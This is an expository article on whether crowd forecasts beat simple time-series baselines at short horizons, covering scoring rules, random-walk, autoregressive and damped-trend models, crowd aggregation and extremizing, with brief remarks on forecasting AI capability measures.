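# Crowd forecasts versus simple time-series models at short horizons, and what the comparison implies for forecasting AI capabilities

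## What is being compared: crowds, simple models, horizons and scores

A crowd forecast combines many people's forecasts into one, for example by taking their median. Some studies call it a human judgment ensemble. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (Lehmann, 2025) lists the European Central Bank, the Virginia Department of Health and *The Economist* among the users of such forecasts. Lehmann also notes that many studies show crowds do better than random guessing, but few compare them with traditional statistical methods.

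Such a test needs a baseline, a simple formula whose forecasts a method must beat to show skill. Most baselines use only the past values of the series. A crowd of any size that cannot beat the baseline has added nothing to what a spreadsheet could calculate in a minute.

### Collecting human forecasts

Economists mostly rely on surveys. The best-known American one is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run since 1990. Every quarter the Bank asks professional economists to project GDP, prices, unemployment, interest rates and other series for the current quarter and the four after it. According to Stark (2010), *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, the questionnaire goes out after the government publishes its first estimate of the previous quarter's GDP, and the panelists reply before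 the first revision a month later. They have about a week to answer, according to Croushore and Stark, and the Bank publishes the results about two weeks after the GDP release.

Online platforms are open to anyone. On Metaculus, a forecasting website founded in 2015, users state how likely an event is, or draw a distribution over a number, and can revise their forecasts until the question closes. Users stake no money, as Metaculus stresses in its account of its method, *Less Noise, More Truth*, but compete for places on accuracy leaderboards and for medals or cash prizes. The published "community prediction" is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Academic teams also post questions there. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, gathered 1,275 forecasts from 442 people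 on six questions, such as the number of cases in Canada by July 1.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of $0.30 implies a probability of about 30%. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared two market designs in a randomized experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. One matched buyers with sellers, as a stock exchange does, and the other used an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. The automated version forecast more accurately, especially on questions with few traders. Thin trading matters in practice because money is spread unevenly across these markets. Trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, two large commercial markets, doubled between May and July 2026, but Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled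 between May and July*, traces most of the rise to sports.

### Who the forecasters are

A crowd may consist of the general public, specialists in the subject, or people with a proven forecasting record. These groups overlap less than one might expect. McAndrew and colleagues wrote personally to experts in infectious disease modeling to ask for mpox forecasts, but only one identified themselves as having taken part. Atanasov and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that education, professional experience and eminence have surprisingly little relation to forecasting accuracy.

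A superforecaster is a person selected for a top accuracy record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. After each season of about nine months, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters in teams together. In the final season, Atanasov and colleagues compared these elite forecasters with everyone else, placing half of each group in a market and half in a poll that asked directly for probabilities. The elite crowds were more accurate in both formats, although the ordinary crowds were three times larger. Whether people traded or stated probabilities made almost no difference. Crowds can therefore differ greatly in quality, and a result for superforecasters does not carry over to a website open to anyone, or vice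 versa.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues summarize decades of experiments on human forecasters in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*. People can notice a break from the historical pattern because they have information that the model lacks. But they also stay too close to the last number they saw, find patterns in noise, expect long trends to flatten, and give ranges that are too narrow.

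### The simple models

Four formulas do most of the work as opponents:

- A random walk, or no-change forecast, takes the last observed value as its central forecast and widens the uncertainty as the outcome gets further away.
- An autoregressive model predicts the next value as a fitted multiple of recent values.
- Trend extrapolation continues a fitted rate of change, often on a logarithmic scale.
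- A doubling-time model assumes steady exponential growth and estimates how long one doubling takes.

McAndrew and colleagues used three of these models, leaving out the general trend line. They chose them partly because each resembles a way a person might reason about an outbreak, expecting the count to stay the same, climb steadily or keep doubling. They thought real people were least likely to reason in the last way, because people understand exponential growth poorly.

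### Forecast horizon

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the outcome. A forecast made on June 24 of the case count on July 1 has a horizon of one week. The horizon can also be zero. When the Philadelphia panelists estimate GDP growth for the current quarter, they are making a nowcast, an estimate of a quantity's current value before the official figure exists.

In AI research, "time horizon" means something unrelated to a forecast horizon. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, publishes a time horizon for each model it tests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR (2026) clarified that this is a measure of task length and not of how long an AI can work alone, since models usually finish such tasks much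 faster than people do. If someone predicts in January what METR's figure will be in July, the forecast horizon is six months, however long the tasks take people.

### Scoring a forecast

A point forecast is one number, while a probabilistic forecast gives a distribution, or at least some ranges with probabilities attached. The simplest score for a point forecast is the absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome. A forecast of 150 cases against an outcome of 180 has an absolute error of 30. Economists often prefer the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Errors of 1 and 7 have an average absolute error of 4 but a root-mean-square error of 5, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

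For yes-or-no events, the standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Always saying 0.5 scores 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecast with no information. Some studies, including Atanasov et al., use a version that adds the squared differences for both outcomes, giving a range of 0 to 2. On that scale, the 0.7 forecast scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 if the event happens, and always saying 0.5 scores 0.5. Anyone comparing Brier scores across studies has to check which version each one uses.

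The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the expected score is lowest at q = p. With a true belief of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 0.9 gives 0.25, the same as reporting 0.5. Statisticians call a score proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score.

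When forecasting a quantity, a good distribution has to represent uncertainty accurately and be reasonably narrow. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) calls these two qualities calibration and sharpness. An 80% range is well calibrated if about 80% of outcomes fall inside such ranges. A forecaster could achieve that with absurdly wide ranges on most questions, but the forecasts would not be sharp.

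The interval score measures both together. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give it for a range from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the range)

For an 80% range, α = 0.2 and the penalty is 10 points for every unit by which the outcome falls outside the range. A range of 100 to 200 scores 100 if the outcome is 150, and 100 + 10 × 30 = 400 if the outcome is 230. A narrower range of 140 to 160 scores 20 if the outcome is 150, but 20 + 10 × 70 = 720 if it is 230.

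Most epidemic forecasts include a median and several ranges. The weighted interval score multiplies each range's interval score by α/2, adds half the absolute error of the median, and divides the total by the number of ranges plus one half. Suppose the median is 150, the 80% range runs from 100 to 200, the 50% range runs from 130 to 170, and the outcome is 180. The median's error of 30 contributes 15. The 80% range contributes 100 × 0.1 = 10. The outcome is 10 above the 50% range, so that range's interval score is 40 + 4 × 10 = 80, which contributes 80 × 0.25 = 20. The total, 45, divided by 2.5 gives 18.

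That result is in cases, like the data, and is lower than the absolute error of 30 because the forecaster expressed some uncertainty. If a forecast gives only a median, its weighted interval score equals the absolute error. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research teams, used eleven ranges and the median.

Scores measured in cases are hard to compare across places of different size, because California's errors would dominate Vermont's in any average. Researchers often report a relative score instead, which is a method's score divided by the baseline's. A value below 1 means the method beat the baseline. If the random walk scores 24 on the question above, the relative score is 18/24 = 0.75. McAndrew and colleagues divide by the random walk's score for the same target at the same horizon. A relative score depends on the baseline as much as on the crowd, so the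 same forecasts look better against a weak baseline than against a strong one.

### What can make a comparison unfair

#### Revised data

Official figures change after publication, as late reports arrive and agencies correct errors. A model later fitted to the corrected series therefore has information that nobody had when the original forecasts were made. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) measures this effect in a Google team's report that its AI-written software beat the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's combined forecast of COVID-19 hospital admissions by 11% in the 2024/25 season (a weighted interval score of 25.9 against 29.1). Bracher and Funk grouped the forecasts by how much the last data point was later revised. Where it changed by at most 1%, the software's relative score was 1.00, meaning it had no advantage.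 Where it changed by more than a quarter, the relative score was 0.69. Nearly all of the gain came from using revised data. The following season, a revised version of the system forecast in real time and topped the leaderboards for three diseases, so the problem was with the retrospective test rather than the method.

Economists address this by keeping dated snapshots of the data, called vintages. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) reserves the term "real time" for tests that refit the model at each date on the data available then. The common "pseudo-real-time" shortcut uses the latest vintage throughout. Stark uses real-time tests for his baselines. McAndrew and colleagues fitted their mpox models retrospectively, so any benefit of hindsight went to the models rather than the crowd.

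#### Different dates

A panelist who answers the Philadelphia survey in mid-February has probably seen January's unemployment rate, while a model fitted to quarterly averages has data only through December. When Stark gave one of his baselines the monthly figures, the survey's lead on unemployment shrank considerably. Differences in timing can also hurt the crowd. Mpox forecasters most often made their last forecast about a week after their first, weeks before the outcome, and outdated forecasts worsen any average that includes them. Lehmann avoids most of this problem by rebuilding the random walk each day, using only exchange rates up to the day before, and scoring it against the crowd's forecast from the same day.

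#### Few independent outcomes

Thousands of forecasts can cover only a handful of events. Lehmann lists 13 currency questions, with an average of 144 predictions each. All 13 concern a currency's value against the US dollar, and 12 ran in the second half of 2022, so a general rise or fall of the dollar would push most of them the same way. If the gaps in score between two methods have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, 13 questions carry only as much information as 13/(1 + 12 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent ones. Lehmann's significance test allows for errors that persist from day to day, but it can't make up for the small number of currencies or the short period. McAndrew and colleagues could score only five questions against their models, all from one outbreak, and name the small number of targets as a major limitation.

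Ordinary significance tests assume independent observations, so they don't account for the problem. Bosse and colleagues warn that these tests then find differences where none exist, and suggest averaging the scores within each forecast date before testing. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced a running test of AI forecasters, also assumes independence and acknowledges that it may overstate confidence, though its questions span many subjects, which lessens the problem.

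Once the data, dates and number of outcomes are settled, two questions remain. When does a crowd beat a simple model at short horizons? And do those conditions hold for measures of frontier AI capability, which have short records and trends that have changed pace?

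## How random-walk, autoregressive and trend models forecast

A crowd's chance of beating a simple model depends on the size of the model's errors, which a short calculation gives for most simple models. Let y be the series, T the date of the last observation, h the forecast horizon in periods, and σ the standard deviation of the random shock in each period.

### The random walk

A random walk moves by a random step each period, and no step depends on the earlier ones. If the steps average zero, the best guess for every future date is the last value:

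forecast = y_T

The error at horizon h is the sum of h steps. The variances of independent steps add up, so the error variance is hσ² and the standard error is σ√h. A forecast four periods ahead has twice the standard error of a forecast one period ahead. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, calls this the "square root of time" rule and notes that the one-step standard error determines all the others. If the steps are normally distributed, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard errors either side of the forecast. With σ = 1, the range is ±1.28 for the next period and ±2.56 four periods ahead.

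The flat line means that a rise and a fall are equally likely, not that the series will stand still. Prices in speculative markets, such as exchange rates, behave roughly this way because traders who could foresee a rise would buy until the price had already risen.

Real steps include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. Nau's monthly changes in the S&P 500 share index from 1950 to 2009 have a standard deviation of 4.2%, yet the index fell 24.5% in October 1987 and 18.6% in October 2008. If the changes followed a bell curve, a drop as large as the one in 1987 would occur less than once in a million months. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) reports the same excess of extreme values in annual and quarterly series from M4, a contest to forecast 100,000 series. Ranges from the formula therefore fail to cover large changes more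 often than they should.

Random walks often rise or fall several times in a row by chance. People tend to see patterns in noise, so they mistake these runs for trends, according to *Human judgment*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook.

### The autoregressive model

A first-order autoregression adds a pull toward an average level. Each period the series keeps a fraction φ (phi) of its distance from the mean μ, and then a new shock arrives:

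y_t = μ + φ(y_{t−1} − μ) + shock

forecast = μ + φ^h (y_T − μ)

With a mean of 10, a last value of 20 and φ = 0.8, a first-order autoregressive model forecasts 18 for the next period, 14.1 after four periods and 11.7 after eight.

Shocks fade at the same rate as the distance from the mean. The shock that arrives just before the outcome counts in full, the previous one counts φ times, the one before that φ² times, and so on. The error variance is σ²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ^(2(h−1))), which simplifies to

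σ² (1 − φ^(2h)) / (1 − φ²)

As the horizon grows, the variance of an AR(1) model's forecast error levels off at σ²/(1 − φ²), the variance of the series around its mean. When φ = 1, the effects of past shocks don't fade, and the model becomes a random walk.

The table gives standard errors for σ = 1. The first two error columns are for each model forecasting a series that follows it. The next is for random-walk forecasts of the autoregressive series, which have error variance 2σ²(1 − φ^h)/(1 − φ²). The last is for a random walk whose average growth the forecaster estimates from ten past changes.

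| Horizon | Random walk | Autoregression, φ = 0.8 | Random walk used on the autoregressive series | Random walk with drift estimated from 10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.81 | 2.37 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.57 | 1.93 | 2.74 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 1.64 | 2.15 | 3.79 |

Even on a series that drifts back to its mean, the random walk's error is only 5% larger than the correct autoregression's one period ahead, rising to 19% at four periods and 31% at eight. At the shortest horizons, then, neither people nor statistical models can beat the random walk by much. These figures overstate the autoregression's advantage, because they assume that the forecaster knows φ and μ exactly.

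The pull toward the mean makes forecasts worse if the mean itself changes. Suppose a structural break (a lasting change in the process behind a series) raises the average level from 10 to 20. An autoregression fitted to the old data still forecasts 14.1 four periods ahead, while the random walk forecasts 20. Castle and colleagues partly correct for this by adding a share of the model's latest errors to its next forecast. Those errors include any shift in the level, but if nothing has changed, the correction only adds noise, so they limit its size. The correction substantially improved one-step forecasts of quarterly, daily and hourly series but did not help with monthly ones.

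In their mpox study, McAndrew and colleagues use an autoregression that models each week's total as a multiple β of the previous week's, with no mean for forecasts to return to. They describe this as a linear trend, but a β above 1 produces compound growth. With β = 1.2, 100 cases become 207 after four weeks. In a growing outbreak, the model is similar to the doubling-time model.

### Random walk with drift

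For a series that grows on average, the random walk with drift adds a constant amount d per period:

forecast = y_T + h·d

Forecasters usually estimate the drift d as the average of the past n changes. The intermediate values cancel, so the estimate is the last value minus the first, divided by n.

The forecast can now miss for two reasons. The h coming shocks contribute a variance of hσ², as before. In addition, the estimate of d is off by some amount, and the forecast multiplies that amount by h. An average of n changes has variance σ²/n, so this part contributes h²σ²/n. The total is

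σ² · h(1 + h/n)

*Prediction intervals*, a section of another online forecasting textbook, has the same formula. With σ = 1, ten past changes and a horizon of 5, the standard error is √7.5, or 2.7, compared with 2.2 if the forecaster knew the drift. Nau leaves out the uncertainty from estimating the drift and widens the range by √h alone, which matters little with his 713 monthly changes but a lot with ten.

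Estimating the drift can give worse forecasts than ignoring it. At horizon h, ignoring a drift of d adds h²d² to the expected squared error, while estimating it from n observations adds h²σ²/n. Estimating the drift therefore reduces the expected error only if d is larger than σ/√n, whatever the horizon. The S&P 500 grew by 0.57% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2%, so it takes about 54 months of data before an estimated drift can be expected to beat a no-change forecast.

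Using only a fraction c of the estimated drift can give a lower expected squared error than using all of it or none. The error is lowest at c = d²/(d² + σ²/n), which is one half when the drift is as large as its standard error. Some of the most successful simple methods halve the trend.

### Trend lines and doubling times

A trend line fitted by regression looks similar to a random walk with drift, but it assumes that departures from the trend are temporary. The random walk with drift starts from the last observation, while the regression line passes through the middle of the data. Nau notes that the regression line hardly moves when a new point comes in. If the last observation is well above the line, the forecast for the next period drops back to the line.

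A forecast from a line fitted to n points has error variance s²[1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/S], where s is the scatter around the line, t the date of the forecast, t̄ the average date in the data and S the sum of squared distances of the dates from t̄. With ten points, the standard error is 1.21s at horizon 1, 1.48s at horizon 5 and 1.73s at horizon 8, growing far more slowly than a random walk's. If the series is a random walk with drift, a forecaster who relies on the line will be overconfident.

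The doubling-time model is a trend line on a logarithmic scale. Let D be the time one doubling takes:

y_t = a · 2^(t/D), so log₂ y_t = log₂ a + t/D

If cases double every D weeks, their base-2 logarithms lie on a straight line with slope 1/D. An error in the slope has little effect at first and then compounds. If cases double every 2.5 weeks and a forecaster estimates 2 weeks, the forecast is 7% too high after one week and 74% too high after eight. McAndrew and colleagues fit the curve to the raw counts, which gives the latest and largest counts the most influence. A regression on the logarithms gives every week's percentage error equal weight.

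### Damped trends

Exponential smoothing updates a running estimate with each new observation and gives older observations less and less weight. With a damped trend, it tracks a level l and a growth amount b. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, write it as

l_t = α·y_t + (1 − α)(l_{t−1} + φ·b_{t−1})

b_t = β(l_t − l_{t−1}) + (1 − β)φ·b_{t−1}

forecast = l_T + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)·b_T

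The new level is a weighted average of the latest observation and the model's forecast for it, with the weights set by α. The new growth is a weighted average of the latest change in level and the previous growth, with the weights set by β. Here φ shrinks the expected growth, whereas in the autoregression it shrank the distance from the mean. If a series is growing by 10 a month and φ = 0.9, the forecast rises by 31 after four months, 65 after twelve and never more than 90. Without damping (φ = 1), it would rise by 40 after four months and 120 after twelve, and continue without limit.

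Many simple models are special cases of this method. Setting α = 1 and the other two parameters to 0 gives the random walk, while setting α = 1, β = 0 and φ = 1 gives the random walk with drift. Gardner and McKenzie fitted the method to the 3,003 series of an earlier contest, M3, and the best-fitting version damped the growth in 84% or 70% of them, depending on how they set the starting values. These percentages overstate the evidence for damping, since a freely fitted φ rarely lands on exactly 1. But undamped trends also tend to forecast too high, especially at longer horizons, according to *Trend methods*, from the same textbook as the drift formula.

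Gardner and McKenzie also justify damping for trends that end abruptly rather than slowing gradually. Suppose the current trend survives each period with probability φ, and otherwise gives way to a new one that is as likely to point down as up. The expected growth h periods ahead is then φ^h times today's, as in the damped forecast, because it averages futures in which the trend continues with futures in which it has ended.

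According to the *Human judgment* chapter, people tend to expect trends to flatten, which can improve their forecasts at long horizons, where trends do tend to weaken, and worsen them at short ones.

### Why simple models are hard to beat

A random walk needs no estimated parameters for its central forecast and only one for the width of its forecast interval. A model with ten parameters fits past data better, but part of what it fits is noise. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, trace the long preference for complex methods to two mistaken beliefs, that the model with the best fit to past data would also forecast best and that patterns stay constant. Simple methods capture the main features of a series and lose less accuracy when the process behind it changes.

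Much of the evidence comes from the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organized since the early 1980s. In an earlier study, published in 1979, a seasonally adjusted random walk slightly outperformed the complex autoregressive models popular at the time. Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020) recall in *The M4 competition* that academic statisticians reacted badly to this result. In the first competition, in 1982, combinations of methods were on average more accurate than the individual methods they combined, and accuracy depended on the forecast horizon, according to the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition*.

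M4, whose results came out in 2018, was by far the largest of the first four M competitions. Participants forecast up to six years ahead for annual series, eight quarters for quarterly ones and eighteen months for monthly ones. The organizers' two baselines were Naïve 2, a seasonally adjusted random walk, and Comb, the simple average of three exponential smoothing forecasts. The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical models. None of the six entries that used only machine learning beat Comb, and only one beat Naïve 2.

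The winning method, however, was complex. Slawek Smyl of Uber combined exponential smoothing with a neural network that learned from all the series at once, and the method's percentage error was 9.4% lower than Comb's. Makridakis and Petropoulos take this as proof that complex methods can now beat simple ones. But only six entries improved on Comb by more than 5%, and some simple methods came close to the best. *The M4 competition* (Petropoulos and Makridakis, 2020), an editorial on the entries, describes one successful entry that took the median of four standard models and another that averaged three. Makridakis and colleagues later applied leading methods from several M competitions to the older data as well. On one of their error measures, a simple average of two automatic models was nearly as accurate as the method that came second in M4.

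To explain why Theta, the best method in M3, did so well, Castle and colleagues reduced it to a short formula. The forecast is the last value plus half the average past change for each period ahead, with a correction for the latest error. Applied to logarithms where suitable, the formula had an error 13.5% below Naïve 2's across all of M4. They designed it after the contest, when they already had the outcomes, so the margin is probably slightly too large. On the daily series, which are largely financial, they found the random walk very hard to beat.

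A similar pattern appeared in a US government contest to forecast world events. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that had to forecast unfamiliar series, often with only a couple of hours' notice. Simple time-series models tended to do better than complex ones tailored to a topic, because the team had too few resolved questions to tune the complex ones.

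M4 does not show how people compare with any of these methods. The organizers removed the names and dates from the series, so nobody could use knowledge of the subject.

### Choosing the window and the scale

The window of history used to fit a model can completely change its forecast. The drift estimate depends only on the first and last values in the window. Nau's 60 years of S&P 500 data give healthy growth, but a ten-year window starting in late 1999, at the height of the dot-com bubble, gives a decline. The window also affects the width of the forecast range. For the dollar-euro rate in August 2009, ten years of data gave a 95% range of 1.350 to 1.486 four weeks ahead, while data from 2008 onward gave 1.306 to 1.530.

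Longer windows average out more noise but include data from older conditions. Castle and colleagues simulated series of 250 observations with occasional large shocks, then forecast six periods ahead. Their best method had an average percentage error of 22.5 when they used the whole history and 14.0 when they used only the last 40 observations. There is no formula for choosing the window in advance, and a forecaster who tries several and reports only the best has fitted an extra parameter without counting it.

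The forecaster also has to choose between a raw and a log scale. A trend adds the same amount each period on a raw scale, but on a log scale it multiplies by the same factor, which suits prices, case counts and most things that grow. Castle and colleagues, using a rule that leaned toward logs, used logs for about 97% of M4's annual series and an even higher share of its other series. A forecast made on the log scale and converted back gives the median outcome. The mean is higher because errors above the median are larger in absolute terms than errors below it. If the standard error on the natural log scale is 0.5, the mean is about 13% higher than the median.

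Forecasts of percentages need a third scale, the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which keeps them between 0% and 100%. If a test score rose from 70% to 80% in the last quarter, continuing the trend for three more quarters gives 90%, 100% and 110% on the raw scale, 91%, 104% and 119% on the log scale, and 87%, 92% and 95% on the logit scale. The choice of scale hardly matters one quarter ahead, when the three forecasts are within five points of one another, but three quarters ahead they differ by up to 24 points and only the logit forecast is a possible score.

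### Totals that cannot fall

A random walk without drift is poorly suited to a series that can never fall, such as cumulative cases. Its central forecast is the last value, which is the lowest possible outcome, so half of its probability falls on impossible values. If the total rises by d per period on average, the forecast h periods ahead is too low by h·d on average. This bias grows in proportion to the horizon, while the random error grows only with its square root.

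Suppose a cumulative case count is 500 and rises by about 50 a week, with a standard deviation of 10. A driftless random walk takes its step size from the root-mean-square of past weekly changes, here 51. Its 80% range one week ahead is 435 to 565, which includes the likely outcome of 550. Eight weeks ahead, its range is 315 to 685, well below the likely outcome of 900. A random walk with drift would forecast 900, as would a forecaster who predicted new cases per week and added them to the current total.

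All five questions on which McAndrew and colleagues compared the crowd with models asked for a total of this kind. To beat the driftless random walk several weeks ahead, a crowd needed to know little more than that an outbreak was still spreading. Beating this baseline at longer horizons is therefore weak evidence of skill, and the same crowd may well lose to a random walk with drift.

A no-change forecast's bias matters less when the series moves in rare jumps. A frontier series, the best score any AI model has reached so far, can stay level for months. If new records arrive at random every four months on average, the chance of no change over the next month is about 78%. The last value is both the most likely outcome and the median, so a no-change forecast is hard to beat on absolute error, although it is still too low on average. Over a year, the chance of no change falls to 5%, and the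 bias becomes the main problem.

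## How individual forecasts are combined and which errors cancel

Random shocks and poorly estimated parameters cause a simple model's errors. A crowd's error depends on how wrong its members are and how much their mistakes cancel out.

### The averaging identity

Let x_1 to x_N be the individual forecasts, c their mean and y the outcome. Each person's error is the sum of two gaps:

x_i − y = (x_i − c) + (c − y)

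Now square both sides and average over everyone. The cross term is 2(c − y) times the average of (x_i − c), which is zero because c is the mean. The rest rearranges to

(c − y)² = average of (x_i − y)² − average of (x_i − c)²

The crowd's squared error therefore equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the forecasts around their mean.

Suppose five people forecast 90, 110, 120, 140 and 165 cases, and the crowd forecast is their mean, 125. If the outcome is 130, the individual errors are 40, 20, 10, 10 and 35, and their squares average 685. The squared distances of the forecasts from 125 average 660. The crowd's squared error is 685 − 660 = 25, so it misses by 5, less than any of the five people. If the outcome is 200 instead, the squared distances from 125 still average 660, but the individual squared errors average 6,285. The crowd misses by √5,625 = 75, only slightly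 less than the root-mean-square individual error of 79. All five forecasts were too low, so little of the error canceled, and the people who forecast 140 and 165 both beat the crowd.

The identity is arithmetic, so it holds even if the forecasters know nothing. It also applies to Brier scores, which are squared errors. It guarantees that the mean does at least as well as the average member, but not that it matches the best one. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on business ventures in which a combination of all 20 language models was less accurate than the best single model. However, using the best member instead requires identifying it beforehand.

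### Correlated errors and shared bias

Suppose each person's error has mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ (rho). The variance of the average is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Adding people shrinks only the second term. The table gives the crowd's standard error when σ = 10.

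| People | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

If the correlation ρ between forecasters' errors is 0.3, averaging ten people's forecasts reduces the error to about 6.1, and adding more people can't reduce it below 5.5. Even an infinitely large crowd is only as accurate as 1/ρ, or about 3.3, independent forecasters. By the same arithmetic, Lehmann's 13 currency questions are equivalent to about two independent ones.

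Forecasters' skill can therefore matter more than how many of them there are. If better forecasters have individual errors of 7 instead of 10, and their errors are equally correlated, three of them have a combined error of 5.1, which is lower than that of an unlimited crowd of the others.

Forecasters' errors are correlated partly because people read the same news and use similar methods, and partly because nobody can foresee some events. Suppose a series is a random walk whose next shock has a standard deviation of 8, and each forecaster adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 6. One person's error is then √(64 + 36) = 10, and the error of ten people's average forecast is √(64 + 3.6) = 8.2. A larger crowd gets closer to the random walk forecast's error of 8 but never beats it.

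*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors et al., 2012) distinguishes this irreducible uncertainty from personal uncertainty, which comes from an individual's ignorance. It gives exchange rates as a case with little personal uncertainty, where experts do no better on average than newspaper readers. In a rigged election in an obscure country, by contrast, somebody knows the answer, and a crowd that includes such people can contribute useful information.

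Averaging does nothing about a bias that everyone shares. If every forecast is too low by b on average, the crowd's expected squared error is

b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

With b = 8 and the earlier values, the average of ten people's forecasts has an error of 10, about the same as one unbiased person's forecast. If a whole crowd underestimates the speed of AI progress, for example, asking more people who share that bias will not remove it.

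### Mean, median or log-odds

The mean depends on the exact value of every forecast, including the bad ones. If one of five forecasters types 1,650 cases instead of 165, the mean jumps from 125 to 422, while the median stays at 120. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared the two on the first thirty forecasts for each question in a forecasting tournament, and the median was generally more accurate.

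Forecasters can also average probabilities on the log-odds (logit) scale. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on combining beliefs, gives the example of three weather models that put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The mean is 35%, the median is 25%, and averaging the log-odds gives 31%.

The choice matters most for extreme probabilities. In another of the thesis's examples, a monster is under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and the other under the second, and neither saw it. Each gives the bed they checked a probability of 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the other two. Averaging the probabilities gives a 50% chance that the monster is under the third bed. Averaging on the log scale gives 95%, because one expert's near-zero probability for a bed sharply lowers the combined probability for that bed.

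Those experts had different evidence. Now suppose one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and nobody knows which to trust. Averaging their log odds gives 3.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging the probabilities instead, which gives 5.5%. That is the right answer if each expert is equally likely to be the one to believe, since half of 10% plus half of 1% is 5.5%. So the better rule depends on whether the experts have separate evidence or one of them is wrong.

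In practice the difference between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds is often small. The thesis reports that averaging log-odds typically does better on real data, citing *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which used forecasts from over 1,300 experts. But when Atanasov and colleagues fully tuned both methods for superforecasters, the Brier scores were 0.156 for averaged probabilities and 0.157 for averaged log-odds.

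### Extremizing

Extremizing pushes a combined probability p away from 0.5:

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

This multiplies the log-odds by a. With a = 1 nothing changes, and with a = 2 a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.84.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why moving a combined forecast away from 0.5 can improve it. First, random errors pull the mean toward 0.5. If the best possible estimate is 0.9, for example, a forecaster can be at most 0.1 too high but as much as 0.9 too low. The median avoids this problem. Second, people who know they lack information sensibly stay closer to 0.5, even though the group as a whole may have most of that information. This pulls both the mean and the median toward 0.5.

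The thesis illustrates the second effect with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two people each see one toss land heads, and each correctly puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. If they saw the same toss, the right combined forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different tosses, it is 3/4, which corresponds to a = 1.6. The right way to combine two identical forecasts therefore depends on how much the evidence behind them overlaps.

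Baron and colleagues looked for the best value of a on 80 two-option questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project. Among people who rated themselves less expert on a question, the best value was 3.08 for the mean, which cut the Brier score from 0.196 to 0.139, and 2.34 for the median, which cut it from 0.184 to 0.153. The best values were lower for self-rated experts, 2.43 for the mean and 1.78 for the median, presumably because they had more information and hedged less. These gains are probably overstated, since the researchers chose a on the same questions they used for scoring. Three years later, Atanasov and colleagues estimated a from earlier seasons and got only 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters.

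*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the extremizing parameter *a* is one more parameter to adjust after the fact. In the model of *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), moving the combined forecast slightly toward 0 or 1 is more likely to help than hurt, but this does not justify a large adjustment.

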